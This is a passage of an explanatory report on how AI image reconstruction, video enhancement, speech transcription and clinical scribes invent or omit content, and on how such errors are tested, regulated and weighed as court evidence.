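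Only one study gave enough detail to calculate the size of an effect on diagnosis, so the reviewers could not combine the results. They also found signs that studies with favourable results on image quality were more likely to be published.

Large reader studies are expensive. Lesion-detection software could analyze thousands of scans instead, but it may not respond to restored images as a radiologist would. In the prostate review, detectors trained on conventional scans did worse on images from deep-learning reconstruction, while human readers were less affected. A drop in a detector's score could therefore mean that the reconstruction lost information, or only that the images differed from the detector's training scans. A hospital that already uses such a detector should test it again before changing its reconstruction software.

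In CT, noise removal is often used to lower the radiation dose rather than shorten the scan. Qurashi (2026), in *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that at very low doses, or when the software is set to remove a lot of noise, deep-learning reconstruction may hide subtle findings or create structures that do not exist. Qurashi describes the evidence on diagnostic accuracy as limited and often confined to one hospital or manufacturer, and calls for separate tests for each clinical use and dose. A good result at one setting does not justify lowering the dose or removing more noise without further tests.

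### What US regulators ask for

In the United States, reconstruction software usually reaches hospitals through the 510(k) process of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, meaning it has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. The manufacturer does not have to show that the product improves diagnosis.

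In its MRI guidance, the FDA recommends laboratory measurements such as signal-to-noise ratio, uniformity and geometric distortion, along with sample clinical images and a radiologist's statement that they are good enough for diagnosis. Manufacturers of deep-learning products often add comparisons with an earlier reconstruction method, and some run a reader study. If a CT manufacturer claims that its software allows a lower dose, it typically tests whether people or a mathematical model can still detect faint objects in a phantom, a test object with known contents. The FDA can request more clinical evidence when a product's technology or claims warrant it.

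These tests can expose blur, distortion and loss of contrast, but they are unlikely to reveal rare false structures. A phantom made of simple shapes does not resemble the anatomy the network was trained on, so it may not trigger the same errors as a patient's scan. A set of 30 sample images would miss an error that affects one scan in 1,000 about 97% of the time. A radiologist who sees only the restored images also has nothing to compare them with.

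A reader study would help detect rare failures only if it were very large. As with inserted lesions, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 patients without a single error. With four readers and two versions of each scan, that would be 24,000 readings. The study would also need a reference good enough to expose every invented lesion. Reader studies are more practical for measuring common effects on diagnosis. Rare failures are more practical to look for by inserting lesions into raw data or by using sFRC, which FDA researchers developed, to find suspicious patches.

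Reports from hospitals after a product goes on sale are unlikely to fill the gap. Manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. But an accelerated scan usually replaces the conventional one, so a hospital that discovers a wrong diagnosis may have no other image to help trace the error to the software. Before buying, a hospital can ask the manufacturer for results from tests on inserted lesions, run with the software version, acceleration and noise-removal strength it plans to use on patients.

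## Deciding whether an enhanced photograph or video can serve as evidence

A hospital can test reconstruction software on hundreds of patients before relying on it. A court usually has one recording of one event, and nobody can film the event again with a better camera. Anyone who wants to use an enhanced version of that recording has to answer four questions, in this order:

1. What does the image need to show?
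2. Does the original recording contain that information?
3. What did the software do to the recording?
4. Can another examiner repeat the processing and get the same result?

If the answer to the second question is no, the last two hardly matter, because software can only make recorded information easier to see or fill in missing information from its prior.

### What the camera recorded

Suppose a person 1.7 metres tall fills 85 pixels of a video frame from head to foot, so each pixel covers 2 centimetres. The frame may clearly show the person raising an arm. But a 15-centimetre phone or small pistol in the person's hand would be only seven or eight pixels long. The gap inside the pistol's trigger guard would be about two pixels wide, and motion blur could easily hide it. So the frame can be good evidence that the person raised an arm without being evidence of what they held.

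An AI-enhanced image of Alex Pretti, whom US federal agents shot dead in Minneapolis in January 2026, led some people to believe he was holding a gun. He was holding a phone, according to the International Documentary Association, which adds that the enhancement also distorted limbs.

An examiner can often test whether a recording could show if an object was a phone or a pistol. The examiner films one of each with the same model of camera, at the same distance and in similar light, and saves both videos with the same compression. If the two objects differ no more than noise alone would explain, the original recording cannot distinguish them either, and a sharp gun in an enhanced version must have come from the software's assumptions about what objects look like.

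The test needs the earliest available copy of the recording, because messaging apps often compress video and discard detail. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, the legal writer Richard Resch advises defence lawyers to insist on the original files with their metadata. If someone has discarded the original after enhancing it, the defence can no longer try other methods or check for invented detail. In that case, Resch suggests asking the court to impose sanctions or exclude the evidence.

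### Brightening, enlarging, combining and generating

"Enhancement" covers operations with very different risks. Brightening changes each recorded pixel by a fixed rule. It adds no detail, but a careless setting can remove some. For example, if the software turns every value above 200 into pure white, greys of 210 and 250 become identical.

Enlargement has to create new pixels, and the methods differ in where the new values come from. The table shows a row of two recorded pixels, with brightness 50 and 90, after a fourfold enlargement:

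| Method | Enlarged row | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 50, 50, 50, 50, 90, 90, 90, 90 | Copies of the recorded pixels |
| Linear interpolation | 50, 50, 55, 65, 75, 85, 90, 90 | Weighted averages of the recorded pixels |
| Generative model (one possible output) | 0, 0, 100, 100, 90, 90, 90, 90 | Patterns learned from other images |

The generative row contains a black stripe that could be part of a letter, yet it would pass a data-consistency test because its first four values average 50 and its last four average 90. Linear interpolation would do worse on this test, with averages of 55 and 85, and it draws a smooth ramp where the object may have had a sharp edge. But the ramp follows from a published formula, so an examiner knows to expect it, and interpolation will not turn a smudge into a readable word.

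The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members come from US law enforcement agencies, publishes guidance on resizing images for court. According to expert testimony summarized in Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, the group considers nearest neighbour the most accurate method for preserving detail in small objects. The blocky result has the advantage of showing viewers how few pixels the camera recorded.

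Combining several real frames can add information that no single frame contains. If each frame has random noise of 20 grey levels, averaging 16 aligned frames reduces it to 5, because the noise falls with the square root of the number of frames. Small camera movements can also help. The earlier two-pixel instrument reads 100 for both the flat patch (50, 50) and the edge (90, 10). Suppose the pixel to their left is known to be 50, and the camera moves one pixel to the left before the next frame. The instrument now records the sum of that pixel and the first of the pair, so the second frame distinguishes the flat patch, which reads 100, from the edge, which reads 140.

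Combining frames works only if the object stayed still or the software tracked its movement correctly. Compression also makes it less effective. Most video formats store a few frames in full and build the rest from changes between frames, so 16 consecutive frames may contain far less information than 16 independent views. Some multi-frame programs also use a learned prior, so an examiner has to check for one before treating the result as a combination of real measurements.

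### Edits that changed more than the user asked for

In September 2026, police in Auckland posted a photograph of an officer and three music-store workers holding a recovered bass guitar. The post described it as a Fender worth NZ$4,299, but the instrument in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and one commenter valued it at $600. According to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written article that draws on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ, the store's manager said the bass really was a Fender and that someone had used AI because it looked "too blurry" in the original photograph. Police confirmed that a staff member had used AI to improve the focus, said this was against their processes, and deleted the post.

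Police had traced the bass through its serial number, so the recovery did not depend on the picture. But someone searching police photographs for a stolen Fender could have ruled out the right instrument. Readers noticed the error only because the logo contradicted the caption. If the model had put an expensive brand's logo on a cheap guitar whose value nobody had stated, the picture would have looked normal.

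An AI tool can alter other parts of a photograph even when asked for only one small edit. An officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT only to add a police badge to a photograph of seized drugs, according to The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025). Police1 reported that the English text on the packaging had become gibberish and that some items were obscured or missing. Department leaders first assumed that the gibberish was on the real packets, as it often is on drug packaging. They discovered the changes when the officer showed them the original photograph.

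In June 2026, police in Vancouver used software to edit the names of accused people out of a photograph of seized cash and drugs. They posted the picture with a "made with AI" label, which drew complaints. CTV News reported that they then replaced it with the original photograph, cropped to leave out the names. Cropping was simpler and could not alter the rest of the picture.

### Reproducing the result

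Two analysts who enlarge the same frame with the same interpolation formula should get the same result, even in different programs. A generative program may start from random noise and produce a different picture on each run, and its developer may replace the model in an update. SWGDE warns that with machine-learning methods "it can be challenging to identify what processes were applied" and to repeat them accurately.

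Getting the same picture by repeating the enhancement confirms that the examiner described the processing correctly, but not that the picture is accurate. Examiners still need that confirmation, because without it nobody can rule out that the picture was selected from many outputs. If a program draws a gun in 10% of its outputs for a certain frame, someone who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one picture with a gun, and could show the court only that one.

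Resch recommends requesting information that would expose this, including the software version, the settings, the activity logs, the number of attempts and the reason for choosing a particular output. Resch also recommends asking whether conventional processing gives a materially different picture, and whether anyone has tested the tool on footage with similar lighting, resolution and blur. The question about testing is the most important for hallucinations, because a complete log of how a program made a picture does not show how often its pictures are wrong.

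Processing sometimes leaves visible signs in the footage, such as waxy skin, glasses that merge with a face, or a tattoo that changes shape from one frame to the next. Resch cautions that the absence of such signs proves nothing. A good generative model will leave fewer of them, so this check is likely to miss the most convincing false detail.

### State of Washington v. Puloka

In 2024 a Washington State trial court ruled on whether a jury could see an AI-enhanced video, apparently the first such ruling in a US criminal case. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a shooting outside a sports bar in 2021. A bystander had filmed about 10 seconds of it on an iPhone. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reported that the bystander first shared the video on Snapchat. Puloka's lawyers argued that he had tried to calm the confrontation, fired in self-defence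 and hit two bystanders by accident.

The original video was blurry and had a low resolution. The defence hired Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker, who enlarged and sharpened it with Topaz Video AI and processed it further in Adobe Premiere Pro. The prosecution accepted the original but objected to the new version. Its expert, the certified forensic video analyst Grant Fredericks, made four main points, which appear in Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* and the Casebriefs summary:

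- The enhanced video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, and no forensic video expert had reviewed the method that produced them.
- It contained information that was not in the original files.
- Objects had changed shape and colour, and compression artifacts had disappeared.
- An analyst could no longer tell which frames the phone had stored in full and which it had built from other frames.

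The pixel count is the weakest of these points, although Resch suggests building a cross-examination around it. Bicubic interpolation, which forensic analysts accept, also produces 16 times as many pixels when it enlarges a frame fourfold in each direction. The source of the pixel values matters more than their number. The changed shapes and colours are stronger evidence, because they may contradict what the camera recorded. A data-consistency test could measure the size of those contradictions.

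Washington courts apply the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires a novel scientific technique to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. The defence argued that Topaz met this standard because video producers widely used it, as Quimbee's *State v. Puloka* explains. Fredericks replied that forensic video analysts in North America and Europe did not generally accept AI enhancement. The outcome therefore depended largely on which group the judge treated as the relevant community.

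On 29 March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough treated forensic analysts as the relevant scientific community and excluded the enhanced video. The defence had not shown that these analysts had reviewed the tool, could reproduce its results or generally accepted it. Racherbaeumer did not know which videos the company had used to train the tool or whether it used generative AI. The judge also ruled that the video was not reliable enough for expert evidence under the state's rules, and that it "does not show with integrity what actually happened". In his view, the risk of confusing the jury and of a long "trial within a trial" about the tool outweighed any value the video had.

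### The case for admitting the video

The defence had a reasonable argument. According to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024), its lawyers called the prosecution's criticisms "exaggerated and overblown" and said that comparing the two videos showed the enhanced one was faithful. The jury could have watched both. Jurors who see only a blurry video also fill in what they cannot make out, and nobody can inspect the assumptions they make. A defendant facing life in prison has a strong reason to show the jury anything that might explain a split-second decision.

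A visual comparison, however, cannot test detail that appears only in the enhanced version, and that detail is the reason for enhancing the video. Racherbaeumer acknowledged having no forensic training, and Topaz Labs itself recommended against using its AI for forensic or legal work. Excluding the enhanced video also did relatively little harm to the defence, because another of its experts could base testimony on the original.

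General acceptance measures accuracy only indirectly, because analysts might be slow to accept a tool that works or might accept one that fails in rare cases. A paired test would measure accuracy directly, using re-enactments of the shooting filmed with a good camera and then degraded to match the phone video. The judge would have learned far more from the error rate in such a test than from the number of film studios that used the software.

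### What the ruling leaves open

*Puloka* is one trial judge's decision, so it does not bind other courts. The jury saw only the original video and convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he was sentenced to life without parole. Around the end of 2025, Resch wrote that no appellate court had reversed the ruling and that no published US decision had approved generative enhancement of video as trial evidence. This absence of contrary decisions supports the ruling less strongly than an appeal court's approval would.

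The facts were also unusually favourable to exclusion. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* points out that a usable original existed and that the defence expert could not explain the tool, and suggests that a court might decide differently without those facts. That is persuasive about the expert, since a developer could supply training records and error rates. It is less persuasive about the original, because a court without a usable one would need the enhanced version more but have no way to check it.

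US federal courts and many states apply a different test, from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which treats general acceptance as one factor alongside testing and known error rates. A well-tested program could satisfy a judge in those courts before most analysts had adopted it. *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's Litigation Section supported the *Puloka* decision but expected courts to accept similar technology eventually.

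Some US judges allow AI-enhanced video as evidence and others do not, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025). Sandra Ristovska, who directs the university's Visual Evidence Lab, adds that not everyone can afford the technology, so inconsistent rules could favour the richer side.

A lawyer might offer an enhanced video as a duplicate, which courts usually admit as readily as the original under the Federal Rules of Evidence. The rules define a duplicate as a copy that "accurately reproduces the original". Resch argues that generative output does not meet this definition, so the lawyer must defend it as expert evidence or as a demonstrative exhibit. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, prefers the demonstrative exhibit and compares enhanced video to reconstructions of how an accident might have happened. This use is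 sensible if the jury understands that it is watching one possible version, but it would not help a lawyer who needs the video to prove what was in someone's hand.

The best-known rulings since *Puloka* concern video that AI generated rather than enhanced. In September 2025, a judge in Alameda County, California, threw out a civil case after finding that a videotaped witness statement was a deepfake. On 30 September 2026, an Arizona appeals court vacated Gabriel Horcasitas's 10.5-year manslaughter sentence because the trial judge had relied on an AI video in which the dead victim, Christopher Pelkey, appeared to address the court. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the judges found the video unreliable but upheld the conviction. According to Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, the court said the video carried "undue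 emotional weight".

The Arizona decision carries more authority than a trial ruling, but it applies only indirectly to enhancement. Pelkey's video opened with a statement that AI had recreated him, and it was part of a sentencing hearing, not evidence of who did what. An enhanced security video has no such statement and appears to show the event itself. If an openly artificial video can influence an experienced judge too much, a jury may find it even harder to discount invented detail in a real recording.

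### Identifying a person or reading a number plate

Enhancement can improve recognition on average because it can make faint differences visible and supply true general knowledge. For example, if a blurred character on a number plate looks like either an 8 or a B, but the format allows only digits in that position, it must be an 8. A network that has learned the format may get it right where a person would hesitate.

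Statistical knowledge is less safe. If the recording fits an 8 and a 3 equally well, and 70% of such plates have an 8, a network that always draws a crisp 8 will produce the wrong plate in 30% of cases. The prior gives an investigator no evidence about this particular car, as with the flat patch and the edge.

Small error rates per character add up over a whole plate. If enhancement raises the share of characters that software reads correctly from 80% to 95%, and errors are independent, the share of seven-character plates read without mistakes rises from 21% to 70%. That is a large improvement for a traffic survey, but when the plate is used to identify a single suspect, there is still a 30% chance that at least one character is wrong. Reading the plate in five enhanced frames may not reduce that chance much, because the network may make the same mistake in each.

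The accuracy of a face search also depends on whether the right person is in the database. Suppose police run 100 searches, the database includes the right person in half of them, and the software always returns its best match. If enhancement raises the success rate in those 50 searches from 40% to 60%, correct matches rise from 20 to 30. The other 70 searches return an innocent person. A developer could truthfully advertise 50% more correct identifications, even though most of the matches were wrong.

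A *Washington Post* investigation cited by the University of Colorado Boulder found that police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after facial recognition software identified them. Those cases may not have involved enhanced images, but enhancement could make such errors harder to notice, because an officer who compares a sharp, invented face with a suspect's photograph may give weight to features that the camera never recorded.

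An invented face can also lead people to reject a correct identification. Social media users enlarged a frame from a distant, low-quality video of a deposition by Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They compared it with other photographs and claimed that differences in facial structure proved the woman in the video was someone else. Such differences are worthless as evidence because a program such as PULSE can produce several clearly different faces from the same small picture.

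It is safer to degrade a clear image of each candidate to match the recording than to sharpen the recording itself. For a number plate, the examiner draws every permitted combination of characters, applies the same blur and compression, and keeps all those that match the recording to within the noise. The examiner might then report that six registrations fit and that one of them belongs to a car of the right model and colour. The investigator can then see what remains uncertain, which a single sharpened plate would hide.

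An enhanced image can be a useful lead if police can confirm it independently, for example with a car's location or physical evidence. The suspect's resemblance to the enhanced image does not count as confirmation, because the image led police to the suspect. The enhanced image may never appear in court. Resch argues in *Digital Parallel Construction* that the most dangerous AI evidence can be an earlier processing step rather than the video the jury sees. Investigators who find a suspect this way should therefore keep the enhanced image, the original and the settings, and disclose them to the defence.

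## Testing transcripts and text summaries for invented content

AI systems that transcribe or summarize can also invent content, though people often treat their output as a faithful record of what someone said or wrote. The tests developed for imaging only partly apply to transcripts and summaries.

Transcription resembles image restoration more closely than summarization does. Silence, noise and mumbled words leave gaps in the input, and the system fills them using a prior about what people usually say. Suppose a doctor mumbles a dose that could be 15 or 50 milligrams. If nine in ten prescriptions for that drug in the training data are for 50, the system will probably write "50 mg". As with the flat patch and the edge, those odds are no evidence about this particular patient.

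A summarization system has no such gap, because it has the whole source. It could avoid inventing anything by copying sentences word for word, so nothing like the half-diameter bound applies. But it has to leave things out. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, distinguishes transcribing speech, which requires fidelity to the spoken words, from writing the clinical record, which requires judgement about what to omit.

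| Imaging | Transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Missing measurements | Silence, noise and unclear speech | Usually none |
| Data-consistency test | Listening to the recording again | Judging whether the source supports each claim |
| Reference image | A careful human transcript | The source itself, which allows many good summaries |
| Erased structure | Missing words | A missing fact that the reader needs |

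A transcriber can write "inaudible", and a clinical note can leave a field blank, but an image restoration system must put something in the null space because every pixel needs a value. A tester of text can therefore count every unsupported claim as an error, even if it might be true. This rule catches extrinsic hallucinations, which a data-consistency test would miss.

Text has no physical forward model, which makes it harder to test. People can speak the same sentence in countless ways, and many documents could lead to the same summary, so a tester cannot calculate a residual. A person or another AI model has to judge whether the source supports each claim, and that judgement can be wrong.

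### The Whisper study

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper on interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others formed a control group. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of recordings from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each.

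Researchers ran the audio segments through Whisper once in April 2023 and again in May, then looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the speaker said. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl to the first transcript and one about dipping sticks in egg wash to the second.

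Manual review confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, because this method misses any invented text that Whisper repeated word for word.

Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these harmful, or roughly one in 200 of all transcripts. Some described violence, and others contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses. A third group contained links to websites and phrases such as "Thank you for watching!", which suggests that the model learned partly from online video.

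Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. Pauses may explain part of the difference, since on average 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia had little or no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the control group. But within each group, the segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the others (42.4% against 40.6% for aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for the control group).

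The researchers also fitted a statistical model that accounted for aphasia, age, word count and other factors. In that model, raising the silent share from 15% to 41% increases the odds of invented text by only about 28%. Pauses therefore seem to matter, but they leave much of the invented text unexplained.

By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. Chance cannot explain such a large drop, because 125 of the segments had produced invented text in both earlier runs. The researchers attribute the drop to an update to Whisper.

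They also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The test favoured the competitors because the researchers had chosen these segments for Whisper's failures, so a service that invented text only in other segments would still have had a perfect score.

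### Newer transcription systems

Recent studies often use recordings that contain no speech. The correct transcript is then empty, so any words in the output are invented. *AURA* (2026) explains why this measures invented content more directly than the word error rate, the standard accuracy score for transcription. That rate combines wrong, missing and added words, and does not identify which words had no basis in the audio.

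*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested how the type and length of a sound affect Whisper's output, and listed the text Whisper most often invented. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the 2025 study found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of non-speech clips. Aparin, Popov and colleagues report a much higher rate for the same model on their own clips in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested other recent systems on noise recordings.

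| System | Study | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations* | 40.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Aparin and colleagues | 86.9% |
| Whisper small | Aparin and colleagues | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-ASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 25.2% |
| Seed-ASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 25.2% |
| FunASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 29.3% |

OpenAI's systems are not the only ones that invent speech, but the table cannot be used to rank systems because the studies used different recordings. The two results for Whisper large-v3 differ by a factor of two, so the choice of clips and settings can matter as much as the choice of system. The rates also depend on which outputs are counted. *AURA* reports one rate that includes outputs containing only punctuation and another that excludes them.

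General-purpose models that accept audio can make the same error. In *HalluAudio* (2026), researchers asked several models what the speaker said in a recording without intelligible speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "She asked if I had seen the movie", and an audio version of GPT-4o gave a sentence about tuition costs. A smaller model, Step-Audio-2-Mini, correctly reported white noise. This is a single selected example. The question also implied that someone was speaking, so a tester should try a neutral instruction as well.

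None of these figures is an error rate for ordinary use. Suppose 2% of a call centre's audio segments contain no speech, and the system invents text in 40% of those. Then 0.8% of all segments are silent ones with invented text. The tester has to measure how much silence the real recordings contain, and also test ordinary speech, where a system can invent text after accurate words, as happened in the AphasiaBank interviews.

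### Clinical note-writing tools

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, so it can make errors in both transcription and summarization. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives two examples of unusual drug names being replaced by common Dutch words that sounded similar. Pantoprazole became "plantenzorg" (plant care), and nebivolol became a phrase meaning "patient reports no fun".

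*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. These included recorded UK consultations with real clinicians and actors as patients, US outpatient encounters, and scripts the researchers wrote. The scribes generated 565 notes, most in August 2026 and the rest in June. A strict review confirmed at least one error in 177 notes (31.3%).

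Some errors show the products drawing on patterns from their training rather than on what was said. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, in which no examination was possible. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product supplied "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Another note replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. Other notes recorded a test as done when the clinician had only planned it.

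The products had no access to patient records, which in a hospital might have supplied the correct name and sex. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The rate also varied by sample, at 43.4% for the UK consultations and 13.5% for one set of scripts.

Published error rates are hard to compare because they count different things:

- **Sentences:** Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% contained hallucinations, of which 44% could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The omission rate was 3.45%.
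- **Products:** In tests of 20 scribes approved in Ontario, 45% produced fabricated content and 30% left information out, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026).
- **Staff:** In an outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of staff who answered a survey had noticed hallucinations.

If errors were independent, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would mean that about 26% of 20-sentence notes contain at least one hallucination. The 45% figure for Ontario does not mean that nearly half of all notes were false.

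The Ontario results on AI scribes come from the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Every product had at least one problem, and most recorded a different drug from the one prescribed (CP24, 2026). But the test used only two simulated conversations (Ars Technica, *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, 2026). A scribe that fabricates something in one note out of ten would still produce two notes with no fabrication 81% of the time, so the audit cannot show which products are safe.

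According to JMIR, physicians objected that the audit ignored the clinician's duty to check each note, and one said that the tests dated from 2024. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a clinician checking a note can see and delete a false statement, but can notice an omission only by remembering the conversation. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Fox and colleagues report that physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes after real clinic visits. Accidental omissions were the most common problem, affecting 18% of the notes.

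Giving the system more input can help, as sampling more frequencies does in MRI. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record medication histories. The scribe made 46 errors in 2,160 items. Ten were omissions and 36 were wrong entries, including a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergy.

### How the review standard changes the error rate

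Fox and colleagues used AI models to find and check errors. The models searched each note twelve times and flagged 13,678 possible errors in total, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different companies then checked each remaining error against the full transcript and note, with instructions to reject it if they reasonably could. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, including some duplicates.

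Two clinicians separately checked samples of the findings. One agreed with 20 out of 21, and the other agreed with all 12. But they also considered all 13 findings in their samples that the strict review had rejected to be real errors. The review may therefore have missed many real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree with any error that someone points out to them.

The researchers then repeated the review on a fifth of the notes, using the same model but more lenient instructions. The share of proposed errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of these notes contained an error.

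An AI scribe's advertised error rate means little unless you know what instructions its reviewers followed. A hospital comparing two products should run both on the same consultations and have the same reviewers apply the same written standard. The reviewers should not know which product wrote each note.

### Summaries that generalize too broadly

A summary can be false without containing invented names or events, for example if it makes research findings sound more general than the original did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied this problem in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 summaries from 10 language models with the source texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles.

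They counted three kinds of broad conclusion:

- a statement about a whole category instead of a specified group or number, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to act

In one of the original articles, weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

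The table shows the share of texts with at least one broad conclusion, for the same 100 medical abstracts. The second column of results comes from a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
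| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models' summaries worse, and across the study it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee do not know why. They report no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the original abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had twice as many broad conclusions as the originals. With only 100 abstracts, the lack of a statistically significant difference is weak evidence that the summaries were faithful.

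The researchers also compared AI summaries of the full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 68% of the AI summaries would have one, which is just over twice the share, not five times. The experts were writing for other experts, and a press office might have produced bolder summaries.

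The definition counts some harmless changes as broader claims, such as rewriting "was associated with" as "is associated with", even when readers would understand both the same way. The study is therefore better evidence of a consistent tendency to broaden claims than of how often a summary would mislead a doctor.

All 10 models date from early 2025 or before, so the table is not a guide to choosing a current model. The notes in *One note in three* provide newer evidence of a related problem, in which a summary sounds more definite than its source. In 32 of the confirmed findings, the scribes recorded planned tests as done, and in another 14 they recorded treatment options as prescriptions or orders.

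### Checking an output claim by claim

The following procedure works for clinical notes and other summaries. For a word-for-word transcript, a reviewer can compare each phrase with the recording instead.

1. Obtain the original source. For a clinical note, this means the recording. If the reviewer uses only an AI transcript, a misheard drug name will look correct in the note.
2. Split the output into separate claims. Keep each claim's qualifiers, such as the dose, the time period and the group studied.
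3. Link every claim to a passage or time stamp.
4. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the source.
5. List the important facts in the source without looking at the output, then look for each one in the output.
6. Have a second person check some of the claims, and record how often the two reviewers agree.

Suppose a patient calls a doctor about a rash, and the recording contains these facts:

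| Time | Content of the recording |
|---|---|
| 0:20 | The patient has had a rash on the left forearm for three days |
| 0:55 | The doctor cannot examine it by telephone |
| 1:30 | Penicillin gives the patient hives |
| 2:10 | The doctor recommends 10 mg of cetirizine once a day |
| 2:40 | The doctor will arrange a blood test if the rash is still there on Friday |
| 3:05 | The patient should call an ambulance if their lips or tongue swell |

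The scribe drafts this note: "Three-day history of rash on left forearm. On examination, red and raised. No regular medication. Cetirizine 10 mg twice daily. Blood test arranged for Friday."

| Claim | Passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rash on left forearm for three days | 0:20 | Supported |
| Examination found a red, raised rash | 0:55 | Contradicted |
| No regular medication | None | Absent |
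| Cetirizine 10 mg twice daily | 2:10 | Contradicted |
| Blood test arranged for Friday | 2:40 | Contradicted |

Only one of the five claims has support. "No regular medication" may be true, but the doctor did not ask, so it belongs in the note only if it came from the patient's record. Qualifiers matter in the blood test claim because a reviewer who looked only for the words "blood test" and "Friday" would find both in the recording and might accept the claim.

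The fifth step then reveals two dangerous omissions, the penicillin allergy and the advice about swelling. A reviewer who checked only the claims in the note would have missed both. The missing words "once a day" need no separate entry, because the entry for the wrong dose already covers them.

### When another AI model does the checking

Checking every claim by hand takes time. The AI-drafted notes in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI* averaged about 37 claims each. An AI judge can check them much faster, but if few claims are wrong, most of its flags may be false alarms, as with the detector for virtual tissue stains.

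AI judges are much worse at noticing omissions than added or altered content. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and measured how often each judge scored the flawed note lower than the intact one. The eight judge designs were right 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions. Guessing would give 50%.

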